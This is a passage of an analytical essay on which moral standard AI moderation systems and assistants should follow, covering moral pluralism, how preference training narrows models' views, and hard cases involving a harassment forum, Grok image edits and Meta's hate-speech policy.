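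*When Lawyers Sing*, a post on economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives a reason to doubt that changes in norms are generally improvements. Where courts follow precedent, each decision both applies the law and slightly changes it. Judges usually describe these changes as correcting errors, but many small changes add up to different law. Social norms change in a similar way, through songs, novels and prestigious people rather than legal argument. People then judge the change by the norms it produced, so it looks good to them, but a change in the opposite direction could have looked just as good to the people who came after it.

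Hanson's doubt undermines the use of later approval as proof of progress, and ProgressGym's scores depend on something close to that. The doubt doesn't justify slavery, because the suffering of enslaved people was a reason against it at the time, whatever later generations came to think. A reader commented that most people seem to think norms are getting worse, which doesn't fit neatly with Hanson's doubt.

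Removing a post today for violating the morals of 2100 would also be unfair, even if a system could predict them correctly, because the post's author couldn't have known them. Predicting future norms therefore seems better suited to giving advice than to enforcing rules.

### Accepting several standards at once

Moral pluralists hold that people can reasonably live by different standards, so a system should accommodate several. Leibo and colleagues describe ways to do this. An assistant could present a range of acceptable views, adopt whichever perspective the user asks for, or vary its answers to match how opinion is divided in a population. Developers could also combine many people's judgements during training.

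A moderator has less room for compromise, because a comment either stays up or comes down. Personal filters would help readers who don't want to see insults, but not a man who is called a gammon where everyone else can still see it. Pluralists also need to say which views are acceptable, or the harasser's standard will count as one more perspective. Leibo and colleagues add that pluralist methods usually combine preferences into one choice, whereas living together may depend more on whether people accept the procedure as legitimate.

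Ordinary training makes pluralism technically difficult as well. Suppose a model is equally likely to give answers A and B, and A earns a slightly higher reward because a small majority of raters prefer it. In the standard theory of reward-based training, the best policy then gives A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is the difference in reward and β measures how far training may move the model from its starting point. If Δ is 0.1, the probability is 73% when β is 10 and over 99% when β is 50. A narrow preference among raters can become a nearly uniform answer.

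Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether such training also damages a model's grasp of the opposing view. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each expressing one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side at a time. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to.

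Most of these failures occurred because the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. Refusals explained only a small share. Training a model to adopt one standard can therefore damage its ability to recognize another, but further training on recognition questions alone restored much of that ability and left the model's usual answers mostly unchanged. The damage may be smaller in deployed systems, because commercial training mixes many aims and these experiments were deliberately one-sided.

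Dierking and colleagues also propose a training method in which the developer specifies how often each perspective should appear. She could choose equal shares, the shares found in a population, or zero for some views. The method can help her reach the shares she chooses, but she needs some other way to decide which shares are right.

### Three hard cases

The four answers differ when a community's standard is in dispute, as in the three cases below. In the first, a forum's members come to treat harassment as a joke. In the second, Grok users asked for sexualised edits of real people. In the third, Meta rewrote its hate speech rule in January 2025, and its Oversight Board opposed part of the change.

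| Answer | Harassment as a joke | Sexualised edits | Meta's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the context | Allows it, unless the provider's safeguards forbid it | Depends on whether the context is Grok's users or the wider public | Depends on whose disapproval counts |
| Fix the morals | Forbids it, if the system recognises the harm | Forbids them | Abstract axioms settle little |
| Anticipate progress | The forum's own trend points to more tolerance | No verdict without a view of what progress is | The rewrite could be progress or a reversal |
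| Accept several standards | Must rank members' views against the targets' | Must decide whether users' views count without consent | Can describe every side but enforce only one rule |

In the harassment forum, even measuring the standard is difficult, because the people who object may leave. Suppose 60 of 100 members accept the jokes and 40 don't. If 30 of the 40 leave, acceptance rises from 60% to 86% although nobody has changed their mind. A system that learns from the remaining members will treat this as a change in the forum's standard. The departures would then make a bad norm look stronger, whereas Leibo and colleagues hope that departures will discipline bad communities.

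Leibo and colleagues discuss a similar danger with companion chatbots. They retell a journalist's account of a man who exchanged racist memes with a friend to shock him, and who reportedly came to believe in them within six months. They suggest that a companion chatbot should represent wider social norms as well as its user's, and object mildly when the user violates them. On the forum, this would mean overriding the local standard with a broader one. The fixed-basis view reaches the same result more directly, but the system still needs evidence of harm, and the people who left may be the best source of it.

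The large number of requests for the edits shows a habit, which is weaker than a norm. Even if the users did expect each other to approve, their agreement would not include the people in the photographs, who never consented. A community's right to set standards for its own members doesn't cover what they do to outsiders. The fixed-basis view handles this case best, because a prohibition on sexualising real people without their consent needs little interpretation. Detection was probably not the main obstacle either, if Willner's quickly written labeller works roughly as he reports.

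Meta's case is the least clear. The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board’s warning* reports that the new rule made allowances for "discourse around transgenderism and homosexuality". LGBTQ+ groups criticised both the allowances and the word "transgenderism", which many people think dismisses trans identity as an ideology. In April 2025 the Oversight Board recommended that Meta write "gender identity and sexual orientation" instead, to keep the policy neutral and in line with human rights standards. Meta must follow the Board's decisions about individual posts but not its policy recommendations, and in March 2026 it was still "assessing feasibility".

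The Advocate, an LGBTQ+ publication, mostly presents the critics' side, though it reports that Meta didn't answer its questions. The critics don't all agree. GLAAD, an LGBTQ+ media advocacy organisation, says Meta is engaging in anti-LGBTQ hate. The Board's recommendation, as quoted in the article, concerns the wording, and the Board had also ruled that two posts mocking trans people did not break Meta's rules.

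An AI system instructed to follow "the current standard" could therefore follow Meta's rule, the Board's recommendation or the expectations of users, who are divided. Meta's procedures favour its rule because the recommendation isn't binding. Those procedures determine which text a classifier receives, but not whether the text treats trans people fairly. Using an axiom about equal human worth to choose between the two wordings would still require an argument about what each one implies.

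### Disagreement and the idea of one standard

Even when nobody disputes whose views count, a community may have no single view for a system to follow. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) took 135 dilemmas from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, with 54,827 user verdicts. They asked 2,159 people to judge two dilemmas each. Before judging them again, some participants saw how Reddit users had divided, some saw how certain each side sounded, some saw both, and a control group saw neither.

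Participants changed their verdict or lost confidence in 5.3% of responses in the control group and 15.9% in the group that saw only the division. In the latter group, the figure was 27.3% for people who learned that they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority. Seeing the division also made some people more confident. Among responses that left room for an increase, 25.9% showed more confidence in the same verdict, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

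Participants saw no new facts or arguments. A system that announces "most members find this acceptable" may therefore help produce the standard it reports, as members in the minority lose confidence or change sides. The study measured only immediate reactions, so the effect may fade. But to find out what its members think, a forum should ask them before it publishes any totals.

Showing people how certain others are could protect a minority view. When participants saw how opinion was divided and how certain each side was, they were less likely to soften their own view if people who agreed with them sounded certain. The other side's certainty had no clear effect. Chen and colleagues note that the protected view could be well founded or mistaken, and that neither popularity nor certainty shows that a moral judgement is correct.

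Following the majority is also unstable when opinion is closely divided. If support for removing a joke falls from 52% to 48%, a system that follows the majority would start keeping every such joke, although only four members in a hundred have changed sides. A system that stores the percentages could detect how little opinion has moved and leave the rule unchanged. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose many divisive dilemmas (in 105 of the 135, the minority was 30–50%), so their sample doesn't show how often this problem would arise.

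### What no better method would settle

Better methods could remove much of the difficulty. Developers could train models to recognise several standards and track when each applied. Forums could survey former members as well as current ones, and look for coordinated attempts to teach a system to be abusive. More capable models might also get better at recognising when a joke hurts someone.

Even a system that interpreted every post correctly, predicted how each person would judge it, and identified when and why people changed their minds would need a way to decide which judgements to follow. In the harassment forum, it could measure exactly how much the members enjoy the jokes and how much the targets suffer, but it would still need a standard for weighing one against the other. For Meta's rule, it could predict the verdicts of the company, the Board and every user, but those predictions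 would not establish whose verdict should prevail. Similarly, an accurate forecast of moral views in 2100 would not show whether they were better than ours.

Answering these questions requires a moral judgement, or a decision about who has the authority to make one. The four answers give that decision to different people: the provider who sets the safeguards, whoever writes the axioms, the researcher who defines progress, or the developer who decides which views are acceptable. Whoever decides can publish the standard and their reasons, and provide a way to appeal that is also open to people outside the community who are affected by its posts.
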